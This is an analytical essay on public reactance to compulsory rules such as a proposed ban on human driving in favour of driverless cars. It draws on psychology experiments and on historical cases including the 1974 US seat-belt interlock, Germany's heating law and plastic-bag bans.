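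A threat to self-image is also a separate matter. A driver with a clean record may take the ban as a judgement that she drives badly, and an employee may take a requirement to use AI as a judgement on her work. Fear of losing one's job is separate too, since a taxi driver might accept the ban if the city paid her enough to retrain.

A survey could separate these objections by asking: "Suppose driverless cars were safer than your own driving, and just as quick and cheap. What would bother you most about a rule requiring you to use them in the city?"

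| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| I could no longer choose to drive | Reactance |
| I would not want a machine to drive me even if I had the choice | Algorithm aversion |
| The rule implies that I am a bad driver | Threat to self-image |
| I could lose work | Fear for one's job |
| I don't believe the cars would be that safe, quick or cheap | Distrust, or a practical objection |
| Nothing would bother me | Little resistance of any kind |

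People often have several objections, so the survey should also let them rate each one. An experiment would be more convincing than either question. The planner could show randomly chosen residents one of three proposals: an optional driverless service, a compulsory driverless service, or a compulsory bus service with human drivers. If the compulsory driverless service caused much more anger than the optional one, compulsion would be part of the problem. If the compulsory service with human drivers caused as much anger as the compulsory driverless one, the AI probably would not be part of the problem.

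### Experiments in which a machine applies the pressure

In Fitzsimons and Lehmann's experiments, University of Pennsylvania students filled in paper booklets, and the advice supposedly came from a magazine or from someone at a taste test. None of it came from a machine, though the researchers presented their work as evidence about the "intelligent agents" that recommend products online.

In the first experiment, 130 students read about four granola bars and said which they would choose. When a health magazine recommended one of the two best bars, 71% of students chose it, but 93% chose it when the magazine recommended against it. Advice from a taste-tester made no significant difference. The second experiment, with 90 students, suggests that people defied the magazine only when they had a real choice to defend. After it advised against the good bar, 95% of students who thought they might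 receive the bar they picked still chose it, compared with 44% of students who expected a random one.

Two more experiments, with 119 and 99 students, used the Hong scale to split participants into more reactant and less reactant halves. After advice against the good granola bar, 79% of the more reactant students chose it, compared with 36% of the others. When the choice was between cars and the advice came from a motoring magazine, the figures were 92% and about 52%. The two halves did not differ significantly when the advice was favourable.

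These effects are much larger than those in the meta-analyses, but most of the percentages come from groups of only about 15 to 30 students. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also didn't test a group without advice, so it is unclear how many students would have chosen the good bar on their own.

Gorny and colleagues used a real AI system. They gave 754 people in the US and the UK 200 points each, worth £2, and asked how many they would pass to a stranger (the dictator game). The system was trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict, from facts such as age and education, whether someone would give up to a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. It was right about 62% of the time in tests. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding gave 31.5% of their points on average, compared with 35.8% among people who saw no prediction.

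The preregistered test did not find that seeing a prediction pushed people significantly further outside the predicted range, so it doesn't show that they were trying to prove the machine wrong. Someone who gives 60 points instead of 80 is still within a predicted range of 51 to 100. The people who gave least, about 29%, had not seen a prediction, because a human reviewer had decided against showing it to them. Reactance to being predicted can't easily explain why they gave so little. More reactant participants fell about 3.8 percentage points further below the predicted range when they saw a prediction, but this exploratory finding needs repeating.

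An older experiment, described by Gorny and colleagues, had a clearer result. Hannah and others (1975) told participants that a personality test had predicted which card designs they would choose. Participants went against the predictions more often when they believed the predictions were fairly or very accurate. But the researchers had misled them about the predictions, and the experiment did not involve AI.

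Unrequested help from AI can also put people off. In a 2025 study by Harari and Amir, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation with help from ChatGPT or a colleague. Unrequested help from ChatGPT threatened their sense of competence more than help they had asked for (an average of 2.70 versus 2.37, apparently on a seven-point scale), and they were less willing to accept it. But unrequested help from a colleague was about as threatening, at 2.83, so AI was not the main problem. In a second experiment with 571 workers, an AI that asked permission before helping was no less threatening than one that went ahead.

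Harari and Amir measured threats to self-image, so their results are not direct evidence of reactance. Research on compulsory technology is more relevant to an employer who requires staff to use AI. *Exploring college students’ resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* cites several studies in which reactance led to negative attitudes towards compulsory information technology and weaker intentions to use it.

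Machines can also pressure people without causing much reactance. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) used virtual animals to try to influence people's behaviour in tasks such as throwing away rubbish. Average reactance stayed between 1.81 and 2.88 on a seven-point scale, however the animals behaved. Politeness can still matter, though. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), people found polite feedback from a chatbot less threatening to their freedom than direct feedback.

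The type of application may matter too. Sankaran and colleagues showed 328 people videos of someone using eight everyday AI applications, and the social media app produced more reactance. Explaining the AI's suggestions reduced reactance to a navigation app. However, participants rated how the person in the video might feel, and people may misjudge how others would react.

None of these experiments permanently took a task away from people and gave it to an AI system. They make it plausible that people will sometimes resist pressure from a machine, but they provide little evidence of how strongly drivers would resist a ban.

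### Restrictions that people do not notice

A planner might also worry about too little resistance. People can't object to a restriction they don't know about, and an opaque AI system can easily hide one. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an online study in which 137 people shopped for a T-shirt while an AI budgeting app influenced their choices. The study had five versions, ranging from no AI influence, through nudges and open restrictions, to a covert restriction. Participants gave their reactions straight after shopping and again after learning how AI can steer decisions. The researchers concluded that people may struggle to react against highly paternalistic AI, and called this a "reactance deficit".

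Brehm's theory would predict this result for the covert restriction, because people must know about a freedom before they can miss it. The result is harder to interpret for the open restrictions, because participants may not have cared much about a T-shirt in an experiment, or may have welcomed help with a budget. The groups were also small, with about 27 people for each version.

A low number of complaints is poor evidence that people accept a restriction. Suppose a bank's chatbot never mentions that customers can speak to a person. The bank might receive hardly any complaints, and its managers might conclude that nobody misses the human service. They could check by telling a random sample of customers about the human option and counting how many use it.

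### A commuter and an enthusiast

Brehm's theory suggests that if a city planned to ban all human driving, a commuter who dislikes driving would react quite differently from an enthusiast.

| | Commuter who dislikes driving | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the freedom | Strong, since she drives to work every day | Strong, and he may consider driving a right |
| Importance of the freedom | Low for driving itself, high for getting to work on time | High, because riding as a passenger does not replace driving |
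| Size of the threat | Small if driverless cars are cheap and reliable, large if they are not | Large, although he can still drive outside the city |
| What it implies for other freedoms | She may worry that the operator will track or limit her trips | He may expect a national ban and the end of cars that people can drive |

The enthusiast will probably react more strongly, and better service would do little to change his mind. A racetrack like those Bhargava and Berkey suggest might preserve some of the enjoyment, but he could not drive there from home or take his children to school in his own car. The commuter might welcome the ban at first. If her driverless car then came 20 minutes late twice in a week, she would realize she had lost the freedom to leave when she wanted, which she did care about.

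The milder group could still produce more opposition because it is larger. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the city's million drivers are enthusiasts and half of them would campaign against the ban, making 25,000 campaigners. If 60% are reluctant commuters and only one in twenty of them would campaign, that makes 30,000. The planner therefore needs to know each group's size as well as how strongly its members feel.

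A survey before the announcement could replace some of these guesses. It should describe the actual rule, including the area, the hours, any exemptions and the price of the alternative, because people can't say how they feel about a threat whose size they don't know. Apart from the question above that separates the different objections, it should ask:

1. How often do you drive in the city, and do you expect to want to in five years?
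2. If a driverless car were just as quick and cheap, how much would you miss driving?
3. Would this rule make a decision that ought to be yours?
4. How angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated does the rule make you, from 0 to 4?
5. What are your reasons for supporting or opposing it?
6. If the city adopts this rule, what do you think it will restrict next?
7. Which journeys would become harder for you, and why?
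8. Would you obey the rule, drive anyway, avoid the city, or campaign against it?

The second and seventh questions help separate love of driving from dependence on a car. The fifth should be open-ended, since a list of likely reasons would omit practical problems that the planner had not thought of. The trait scale is optional. It might help explain why two people with similar journeys react differently, but it would add 11 questions and would not help the planner improve the rule.

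If the survey also compares different versions of the proposal, about 100 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical effect in the meta-analysis. An effect half as large would need about 400 per version. To compare commuters with enthusiasts, the planner would need that many people from each group for each version, so the survey should recruit extra enthusiasts and then weight the answers to match the population. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the answers will be more reliable for finding out who objects and why than for forecasting how many people will break the rule.

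## Choosing the form of the restriction

A city could keep human drivers out of its centre by fining them, or by requiring cars to switch off their manual controls at the boundary. People might react very differently to the two methods. The best evidence on this comes from earlier restrictions on drivers, motorcyclists, householders and shoppers.

| Restriction | How it worked | Who it covered | What became of it |
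|---|---|---|---|
| US seat-belt interlock, 1973 | The car would not start until people in front fastened their belts | Buyers of new cars | Congress ended it after 14 months |
| US seat-belt laws, from 1984 | Police could fine people for not wearing a belt | Drivers and front passengers in almost any car | Nearly every state still has one |
| US motorcycle helmet laws, from 1967 | Police could fine riders for not wearing a helmet | All riders | Many states repealed or weakened theirs after 1976 |
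| German heating law, 2023 | New heating had to use at least 65% renewable energy | Owners installing new heating | The governing parties agreed in 2026 to drop the 65% rule |
| Plastic-bag rules in Austin and Dallas | Shops could not give out free plastic bags | All shoppers in the city | Both cities repealed them |

### The seat-belt interlock

The US government required belts in new cars from 1968, but few people wore them. In cars from the model years 1968 to 1971, 9% to 16% of drivers wore only a lap belt and 1% to 6% wore a shoulder belt as well, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a report for Congress. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, wanted air bags or automatic belts, but these were not ready. From January 1972 it let manufacturers install a light and buzzer instead, which ran for at least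 a minute if someone set off unbelted. Many drivers permanently silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

NHTSA then chose a device that was harder to bypass. From 15 August 1973, new cars without automatic protection had an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had sat down and then fastened their belts. NHTSA meant this as a stopgap until air bags arrived.

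It did very little testing first. The Transportation Research Board found only one earlier study that NHTSA had funded, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, about half of trips with buzzers, and 56% of trips with the interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. A separate study of privately owned cars found that buzzers had no significant effect, probably in part because people tamper with their own cars more readily than with rented ones.

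Manufacturers had only about six months to prepare, and the interlock had many faults. A former Ford employee, writing in The Detroit Bureau, recalled that a bag of groceries or a dog on the front seat could stop the car from starting. He had worn belts faithfully for years, but he had to lean out of the door to reverse down his long, curving driveway. This meant fastening his belt to start the engine, unfastening it to back out, and fastening it again on the road. Cars had a bypass button for emergencies, but it sometimes failed too, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

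Even so, the interlock worked much better at first than the rental study had suggested. Observers at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars were wearing a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only the buzzer. In another survey, covering 19 cities, the figures were 67% and 28%. The 1974 cars also had a new combined lap and shoulder belt, so the interlock may not account for all of the difference.

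The gain shrank over time. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) tracked people in the front seats of 1974 cars. The share wearing both lap and shoulder belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 40% in December and 35% the following June. Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, which may explain part of the fall. But use of any belt in these cars was still 43%, compared with 20% in 1973 cars.

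It is harder to say how many owners defeated the interlock. If 59% of drivers were wearing belts, the other 41% had got round it, but some had probably just unbuckled after starting the engine. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly wrote in a column at the time that 41% had found ways to bypass the system, and that she was one of them. NHTSA (1974) had told an enquirer that dealers could not legally disconnect interlocks as part of a sale, though a wider ban then before Congress would have exempted owners.

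Other owners wrote to Congress. The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, impressed by the volume and anger of the letters, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. Westefeld and Phillips report that many people resented being forced to buckle up, which sounds like reactance. But people who couldn't start their cars because of their shopping also had a valid objection, and it is unclear how much of the opposition a more reliable device would have prevented.

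The law of 27 October 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or buzzers that lasted longer than eight seconds. It also let owners disable the interlocks they already had and gave Congress 60 days to veto any future air-bag standard, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars Less Safe*. The interlock, a stopgap, had therefore made it harder for NHTSA to require the air bags it originally wanted.

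NHTSA replaced the interlock with a warning lasting four to eight seconds, which had almost no effect. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers wore belts with the warning and 12.8% without it. Congress did not lift the eight-second limit until 2012, 38 years later. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still bars NHTSA from requiring interlocks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a front-seat warning that continues until the person buckles up, at least once the car is moving faster than about 6 mph. Manufacturers were due to comply by September 2026, but in April 2026 NHTSA gave them until September 2028.

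This long delay probably causes few deaths today, because manufacturers have improved the warnings voluntarily. About 93% of cars from the 2022 model year had a front-seat alarm lasting at least 90 seconds, and NHTSA expects the new front-seat rule to save only about 22 lives a year. The delay presumably caused more deaths in the 1970s, when few people wore belts. The former Ford employee estimated that 175,000 people had died unnecessarily in the 35 years after Congress ended the requirement. He assumed that the interlock would have saved 5,000 lives each year, but most Americans later started wearing belts without it.

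### Laws requiring belts and helmets

In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts. That year the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, also ordered manufacturers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. The offer gave car manufacturers a strong reason to support such laws, and they lobbied for them across the country. Forty-two states had one by 1992. Belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 and 75% in 2002, according to the Transportation Research Board. It reached about 92% in front seats in 2022.

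Seat belt laws were unpopular at first. In a 1978 national survey, people preferred automatic protection by two to one over being forced to wear belts, whether by an interlock or by fines. David Hollister, a Michigan legislator who proposed a belt law in the early 1980s, received hate mail comparing him to Hitler. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their states' laws in 1986, though both states later passed new ones.

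Several things may explain why belt laws lasted and the interlock did not. A driver who objected to a belt law could still start the car unbelted and risk a fine. Enforcement was also weak at first in many states, where "secondary" laws let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping her for something else. Some states later moved to "primary" laws, which let police stop her for the belt alone. By then belts were also more comfortable, and more people believed that they worked.

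Fewer people wore seat belts where enforcement was weak. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states with primary laws and 69% elsewhere. States that pass strict laws may differ in other ways, but *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a review, cites research in which belt use rose by 14% in states that switched from secondary to primary laws. Automated enforcement can also increase belt use substantially. After Riyadh introduced cameras that detect unbelted drivers, belt use rose from 34% to 76%, according to *The effectiveness of introducing detection cameras on compliance with mobile phone and seatbelt laws*. The study had no comparison city, so other changes may explain part of the increase.

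Motorcycle helmet laws show that a legal duty can also fail. From 1967 the US federal government threatened to withhold highway money from states that did not require motorcyclists to wear helmets, and by 1975 nearly every state required them. Many riders objected that a helmet protects only the person wearing it and organised against the laws. Congress removed the threat in 1976, and within a few years more than half of the states with helmet laws had repealed them or limited them to young riders.

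In states that repealed their helmet laws, helmet use fell from nearly all riders to roughly half. Watson, Zador and Wilks (1980), in *The repeal of helmet use laws and increased motorcyclist mortality*, estimated that deaths typically rose by almost 40%. Some of the increase may have come from people riding more once helmets were optional. But helmets greatly reduce fatal head injuries, so repeal very likely caused many of the additional deaths. Today, fewer than half of the states require all riders to wear helmets.

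Helmet laws and belt laws both made people protect themselves, so this shared purpose cannot explain why belt laws were more durable. Support probably mattered more. Many states had passed helmet laws to keep federal money, and had little reason to defend them once the money no longer depended on them. Opponents of helmet laws were also well organised and thought of riding as part of who they were. Most drivers did not feel that way about driving without a belt, and the car industry supported belt laws.

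A ban on human driving would face opponents more like the motorcyclists, including driving enthusiasts who already belong to clubs. They could not argue that their driving endangers only themselves, but they might still fight the ban for longer than a city council would defend it, if the council had passed it only to qualify for a grant.

### Germany's heating law

Belts and helmets are cheap, and most drivers affected by belt laws already had belts in their cars. A ban on human driving would make people replace expensive equipment they rely on every day. Germany's heating law is a better comparison in this respect. In September 2023 the German parliament passed a law requiring new heating systems to use at least 65% renewable energy. For most owners of single-family houses, this meant buying an electric heat pump instead of a gas or oil boiler.

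The backlash started months earlier, when the press published a leaked draft that would have applied the rule to almost all new heating from January 2024, less than a year later. Opponents said that heat pumps cost too much and would not suit many old houses, and that there were too few installers. They also disliked the government telling them how to heat their homes. The governing parties argued about the plan in public, and in July the Constitutional Court halted the final vote because members of parliament had not had enough time to consider the bill.

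The government made large concessions to get the law passed. People could keep and repair working boilers, and the state offered to pay up to 70% of the cost of replacing them. From January 2024 the 65% rule applied only to new buildings in new developments. For other buildings it would start once the local authority had planned its future heat supply, which large cities had to do by mid-2026 and smaller towns by mid-2028.

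Many households responded by buying boilers while they still could. Industry figures show that Germans bought about 790,000 gas boilers in 2023, roughly a third more than in 2022, and that sales of oil boilers roughly doubled. Heat-pump sales also rose, from about 236,000 to 356,000, then fell to about 193,000 in 2024. They recovered to around 300,000 in 2025 and overtook sales of gas boilers. Gas prices, which had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and changes to government subsidies also affected sales. But a boiler can last 20 years or more, so a rush to buy them could cancel out some of the law's benefits for a long time.

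The effect on votes is less certain. Support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany, which opposed the heating law, rose in national polls from about 15% at the start of 2023 to more than 20% by the autumn. Voters were also worried about immigration and inflation at the time, so we can't tell from the polls alone how much the law contributed.

The parties that formed a new government in 2025 promised to abolish the law. In February 2026 they agreed on a replacement without the 65% rule. Owners would be free to install new gas and oil boilers, as long as these used a growing share of climate-friendly fuel from 2029.

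A ban on selling new human-driven cars, which Bhargava and Berkey propose, could cause a similar rush. Drivers would have a strong incentive to buy a new car just before the ban and keep it for as long as possible. A planner could reduce this problem by announcing in advance that cars bought after a certain date would not qualify for an exemption, but that would anger people who needed to replace a car.

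### What remains after repeal

Repeal does not always return people to what they were doing before. *Are We Worse Off After Policy Repeals?* (Puranam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied two Texas cities that had stopped shops from giving out free plastic bags. Austin banned the bags for five years, while Dallas charged a fee for five months. Many people had been lining their bins with the free bags, so they began buying bin bags instead, a spillover onto behaviour the rules did not cover. According to a summary by the American Marketing Association, the rules raised sales of bin bags by 68% in Austin and 71% in Dallas.

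After the repeals, sales stayed high in Austin. In Dallas they took 13 months to return to their old level, much longer than the fee had lasted. The researchers suggest that Austin's longer rule formed stronger habits. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two cities, and Austin had a ban rather than a fee.

The researchers also asked whether the extra bin bags could have made the policies harmful overall. They had no data on how many shopping bags people used, so they calculated that the rules would have needed to save one bag every five shopping trips in Austin and one every seven in Dallas to offset the bin bags. They thought shoppers had probably saved more than that, in which case both policies reduced plastic use despite the spillover and the repeal.

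The interlock had a smaller lasting effect on behaviour. A later NHTSA survey found that 29.2% of people driving 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 21.1% in 1976 cars, according to Automotive Fleet. Robertson, in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, found that about two-thirds of drivers were unbelted in cars from all three model years, 1974 to 1976. Many owners had disconnected the device early, so they may never have formed the habit of wearing belts.

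Repealing a ban on human driving after five years could leave a city very different from how it was before the ban. Many residents would have sold their cars, and some young adults would never have learned to drive. A planner who wanted less human driving might welcome this, but it would be a problem if the city repealed the ban because driverless cars had proved dangerous. Repeals are common enough that planners should think about this in advance. Researchers counted almost 100 environmental policies that American governments repealed between 2016 and 2020.

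### Four choices about design

These cases are not a random sample of restrictions. People remember the interlock because it failed badly and belt laws because they saved many lives. The belt requirement of 1968 was one of 19 original federal car-safety standards, and most people could not name the others. A planner who looked only at famous cases would probably overestimate how often restrictions cause uproar. Taking every car-safety rule from a given period and recording what happened to each would be more reliable.

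The cases also differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most. The interlock was a device, it was unreliable, it was introduced at short notice, and few people wore seat belts at the time. Any of these could have made the policy fail. The comparisons can still inform four choices that any planner has to make, but they support only modest conclusions.

One choice is whether to enforce the restriction with a device or a legal duty. A device can apply the rule on every trip without police, but it also applies the rule when it shouldn't. Suppose a woman needs to drive her husband to hospital and no driverless car is available. If the city enforces its ban with fines, she can drive him and contest the fine later, but if her car switches off its controls at the boundary, she can't drive him at all. A legal duty therefore seems safer, at least until the device makes very few errors.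 The main disadvantage of a legal duty is that some people will break it.

If the planner chooses a device, the device probably needs an override. The Transportation Research Board notes that people tend to find a system less acceptable the more intrusive it is, and that a system they get around may achieve nothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested a milder interlock that let drivers start the engine but kept them from shifting into gear for up to 30 seconds unless they buckled up. According to The Day, 32 Maryland drivers in the trial who did not always wear seat belts spent a week in a car with a belt reminder, and half of them switched to a car with the interlock for the second week. Belt use rose from 85% to 89% of travel among the drivers who switched, and fell from 77% to 69% among those who kept the reminder.

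Six of the 16 drivers with the seat-belt interlock got round it at least once, by waiting for it to switch off or by unbuckling during the trip. Even so, about 80% of all participants found this kind of interlock acceptable, while only 32% favoured one that blocked the ignition. The sample was small, and the drivers knew they would soon give the cars back.

The Institute estimated that such interlocks could save at least 718 lives a year nationwide, and another 358 if nobody could bypass them. On these figures, allowing a bypass gives up a third of the possible benefit. Assuming repeal would leave no benefit, the strict version is better only if it is more than two-thirds as likely to survive as the mild one. After what happened in 1974, a planner might reasonably doubt that the strict version would be that likely to survive.

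The planner must also decide whether to cover only new equipment or also equipment already in use. Covering only new cars costs owners less but takes effect more slowly, and it gives people a reason to keep their old cars, as German households did with their boilers. Seat belt laws avoided this problem by applying to both old and new cars, and most drivers paid nothing to comply. A ban on human driving could cost a driver thousands of dollars, so including old cars would be much harder to defend unless the city helped to pay.

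Results from people who choose new equipment can mislead planners about everyone else. In 1963 only 9% of American cars had seat belts, mostly because the owners had wanted them, and 47% of people with belts always wore them on local trips, according to *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*. Once every new car had belts, a much smaller share of people who had them wore them. Similarly, residents who volunteer for a trial of driverless cars may be much happier with them than residents who have no choice.

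The last choice is how much notice to give. Six months was too short to make the interlock reliable. Longer notice allows more testing, but it gives opponents time to organise and buyers time to stock up. In the dispute over NHTSA's new belt warnings, the car industry's main association said manufacturers usually need 24 to 36 months to check new software on a single model, while safety campaigners thought one year was enough for the rear-seat warnings. A planner could settle part of this by testing the device in privately owned cars for several months and setting the length of notice by how many faults appear.

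Planners may also have a legal duty to consider public reaction. A US appeals court held in 1979 that NHTSA could not do its job without considering public reaction, because a safety system may not work if the public refuses to cooperate. The agency cites that ruling in its 2025 rule on seat belt warnings.

### Speed limiters and impaired-driving technology

The European Union's rule on speed limiters is mild on all four choices. Since July 2024 every new car sold in the EU has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras or maps to work out the speed limit. Manufacturers can choose a system that slows the car or one that only warns the driver. Drivers can override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator or turn it off for the rest of the trip. The EU adopted the rule in 2019 and applied it to new models first, in 2022. Some drivers complain that the warnings are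 annoying and that the system misreads signs, but they can silence it in a few seconds, which probably makes the rule more acceptable and less effective.

The United States has no federal requirement for speed limiters in cars. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made new cars warn drivers who exceeded the limit by more than 10 mph. Virginia chose a narrower approach. Since July 2026 its courts have been able to order limiters for some people convicted of reckless driving. In 2004 the Transportation Research Board similarly recommended seat-belt interlocks for high-risk groups such as convicted drunk drivers.

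Technology that stops impaired people from driving is a closer parallel to the interlock, because it could keep a car from moving. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed the statute's November 2024 deadline without having proposed a standard. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", though the law does not require a way for police to turn cars off remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off funding for the requirement. The 1974 ban does not apply because it covers only seat-belt interlocks.

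The benefits could be much larger than those of a belt warning, because alcohol is involved in more than a quarter of US road deaths. But even a very accurate device would block many sober drivers. Suppose each of the million drivers in the example city makes three trips a day, and the device wrongly blocks one sober trip in 10,000. It would block about 300 sober trips a day, or around 110,000 a year. If it also prevented all 17 of the city's yearly deaths from drunk driving, that would be roughly 6,500 wrongly blocked trips for each life saved. With an error rate of one in a million, it would be about 65.

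An ordinary override would defeat the purpose, because drunk drivers would use it too. A second test might work better. If a camera system wrongly flagged a tired nurse as drunk after a night shift, she could pass a breath test and drive home. But a breath test only measures alcohol, so it would not help if the car had stopped her for being tired. NHTSA could therefore require the technology for alcohol first, and let cars warn tired drivers rather than stop them until the sensors improve.

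## Using trial periods and setting a firm date

A city that plans to close its centre to human drivers can announce a permanent closure from a set date, or it can try the closure for a year and then decide. Some psychological experiments support announcing a permanent closure, because people seem to come to accept rules they cannot change. But people often like congestion charges better after experiencing them, which seems to support a trial.

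### Certain and uncertain rules

Reactance research predicts that people will value a freedom more once someone restricts it. Other research predicts that, because the restriction seems settled, people will rationalize it, coming to see it more favourably and the lost freedom as less valuable. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the result depends on whether the restriction is absolute, meaning that people believe it is certain, complete and permanent. A law that stopped all elderly people from driving would be absolute. It would be nonabsolute if some of them could still drive, if it still needed approval, if the police could hardly enforce it, or if opponents might get it repealed.

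Their first experiment involved 76 undergraduates with an average age of 19. All read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. The last group read that the change would take effect if most government officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

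Students who read about the definite rule viewed lower limits more favourably than students who read about no rule, and those who read about the uncertain rule viewed them less favourably. Both differences were borderline, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The pattern was clearer among students who drove often, with p-values of 0.02 for both differences. Students who rarely drove showed neither reactance nor rationalization.

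The second experiment, with 258 American adults, was about a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants read about no ban, a definite ban, a ban that officials had a small chance of rejecting, or a ban that officials had a reasonable chance of rejecting. They then rated how important using a phone while driving was to them and how much stopping would bother them. Compared with no ban, the definite ban made phone use seem less important, and both uncertain bans made it seem more important. The ban that was almost certain to pass provoked about as much reactance as the less likely one.

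For half of the participants, the ban was in India. This tested whether people like a definite rule because it sounds sensible or because nobody appears to oppose it. If either were true, a definite ban in India should also have changed their opinions. The Indian versions made no significant difference, so people seem to have been responding to the prospect of losing a freedom themselves.

This evidence is weak. The first experiment had about 25 people in each group and the second about 32, far short of the 100 or so per version that a planner's survey would need. Some p-values in the second experiment may also be too low, because Laurin and colleagues appear to have calculated them as if each comparison involved four groups instead of two. If the rest of their figures are right, the p-value for the definite ban compared with no ban would rise from 0.02 to about 0.06, and the p-value for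 the almost certain ban compared with no ban would rise from 0.04 to about 0.10. The differences between the American and Indian versions would still be significant.

No direct replication appears to exist. The closest may be *Turning Restriction Into Change*, which tested about 110 people and compared a voluntary environmental scheme with two compulsory ones, only one of them absolute. Average reactance was 2.13 for the voluntary scheme and 2.28 and 2.51 for the compulsory ones, though the paper is inconsistent about which compulsory scheme scored higher. Neither difference was significant. If an absolute rule makes people more favourable than no rule, the absolute scheme should have produced the least reactance, but the voluntary scheme had the lowest average.

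Some of the older research on rationalization has also held up badly. In a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, people who agree to write an essay for a position they oppose later move towards it. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat this result, which failed. The failure is a reason to be less confident in the 2012 findings, but it does not refute them, because writing an essay is very different from living under a ban.

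Laurin and colleagues also thought that some absolute rules, such as a law requiring the state to arrange all marriages, would be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize. Most commuters would probably not see a driving ban that way, but some car enthusiasts might.

### Whether opposition fades once a rule starts

Students reading about a hypothetical speed limit may not behave like people facing a real one. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) therefore examined three real changes shortly before and after they took effect. San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect thought it less inconvenient, and less of an infringement of their rights, than those surveyed the day before.

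The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, where the government was banning smoking in certain places. Smokers first reported how often they smoked there, and later had to recall it. Those who answered the second survey before the ban began gave about the same frequency as the first time, while those who answered after it began gave a lower one. Laurin's interpretation was that they had adjusted their memories so that the ban would seem a smaller loss, according to Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*

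In the third study, 621 Americans gave their views of Donald Trump in December 2016 and again in the weeks before and after his inauguration in January 2017. People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive after the inauguration as before it, even if they disliked him and had learned nothing new about him. Everyone had known for months that Trump would take office, so certainty did not produce the whole effect. Laurin thinks an event's arrival makes it feel more real. However, Trump's approval rating fell during most of 2017, so a boost in the first week is a poor guide to opinion a year later.

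*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) covered a longer period and many more people. It used existing surveys of 49,674 people on workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seat-belt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands. It also reported six preregistered experiments with 4,629 people in total. According to Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), British and German participants gave their views on measures such as a vaccine mandate, a speed limit, and taxes on alcohol and meat. Half read that the measure was about to start, and half that it had been in place for a year.

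Reactance was lower when the measure was already in place, in both the surveys and the experiments. Granulo and his co-authors think this is because people who expect a rule focus on their personal losses, while people already living under it focus more on the gains to society. In one experiment, stressing the benefits to society in advance reduced the initial reactance.

These studies suggest that people like an uncertain rule least, a certain rule better, and a rule already in force best. No single experiment seems to have compared all three. The explanations also lead to different advice. The city should settle the rule early if certainty matters most, but if attention to losses matters most, an early announcement might only give people longer to think about what they will lose.

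Granulo and his co-authors conclude that public opposition is shorter-lived than people thought. A planner should be cautious about relying on this, partly because participants in the experiments only imagined that the rule had been in place for a year, without having waited for late taxis or paid the tax. The description also implied that the rule had lasted the year, so participants could reasonably have assumed that it had not gone badly.

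The surveys of real rules have a different weakness. Researchers can measure opinion a year after a rule takes effect only if the rule lasts that long. In February 2022 Austria made Covid vaccination compulsory for almost all adults. It suspended the law in March, before fining anyone, and repealed it that summer. The seat-belt interlock lasted only 14 months. Surveys of established smoking bans and seat-belt laws leave out cases like these, so they will make opposition look more temporary than it is.

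Real rules also remain uncertain after they take effect, because courts can strike them down and the next government can repeal them. For example, a city council could pass a "permanent" ban on human driving two years before an election in which the main opposition party promised to end it. Drivers would have good reason to think they could still get the freedom back, so Laurin's theory would predict reactance.

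Support for a rule can also rise for reasons other than living under it. *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior* describes surveys from before and after England introduced a five-pence charge for plastic bags. Support for the charge increased within a month of its start, but it also increased in Wales and Scotland, which already had charges. News coverage or a general change in attitudes to plastic may therefore explain part of the rise in England. *A multi-country survey of public support for food policies* found some evidence that support is greater where a policy is further along, but governments may be quicker to adopt policies that their voters already like.

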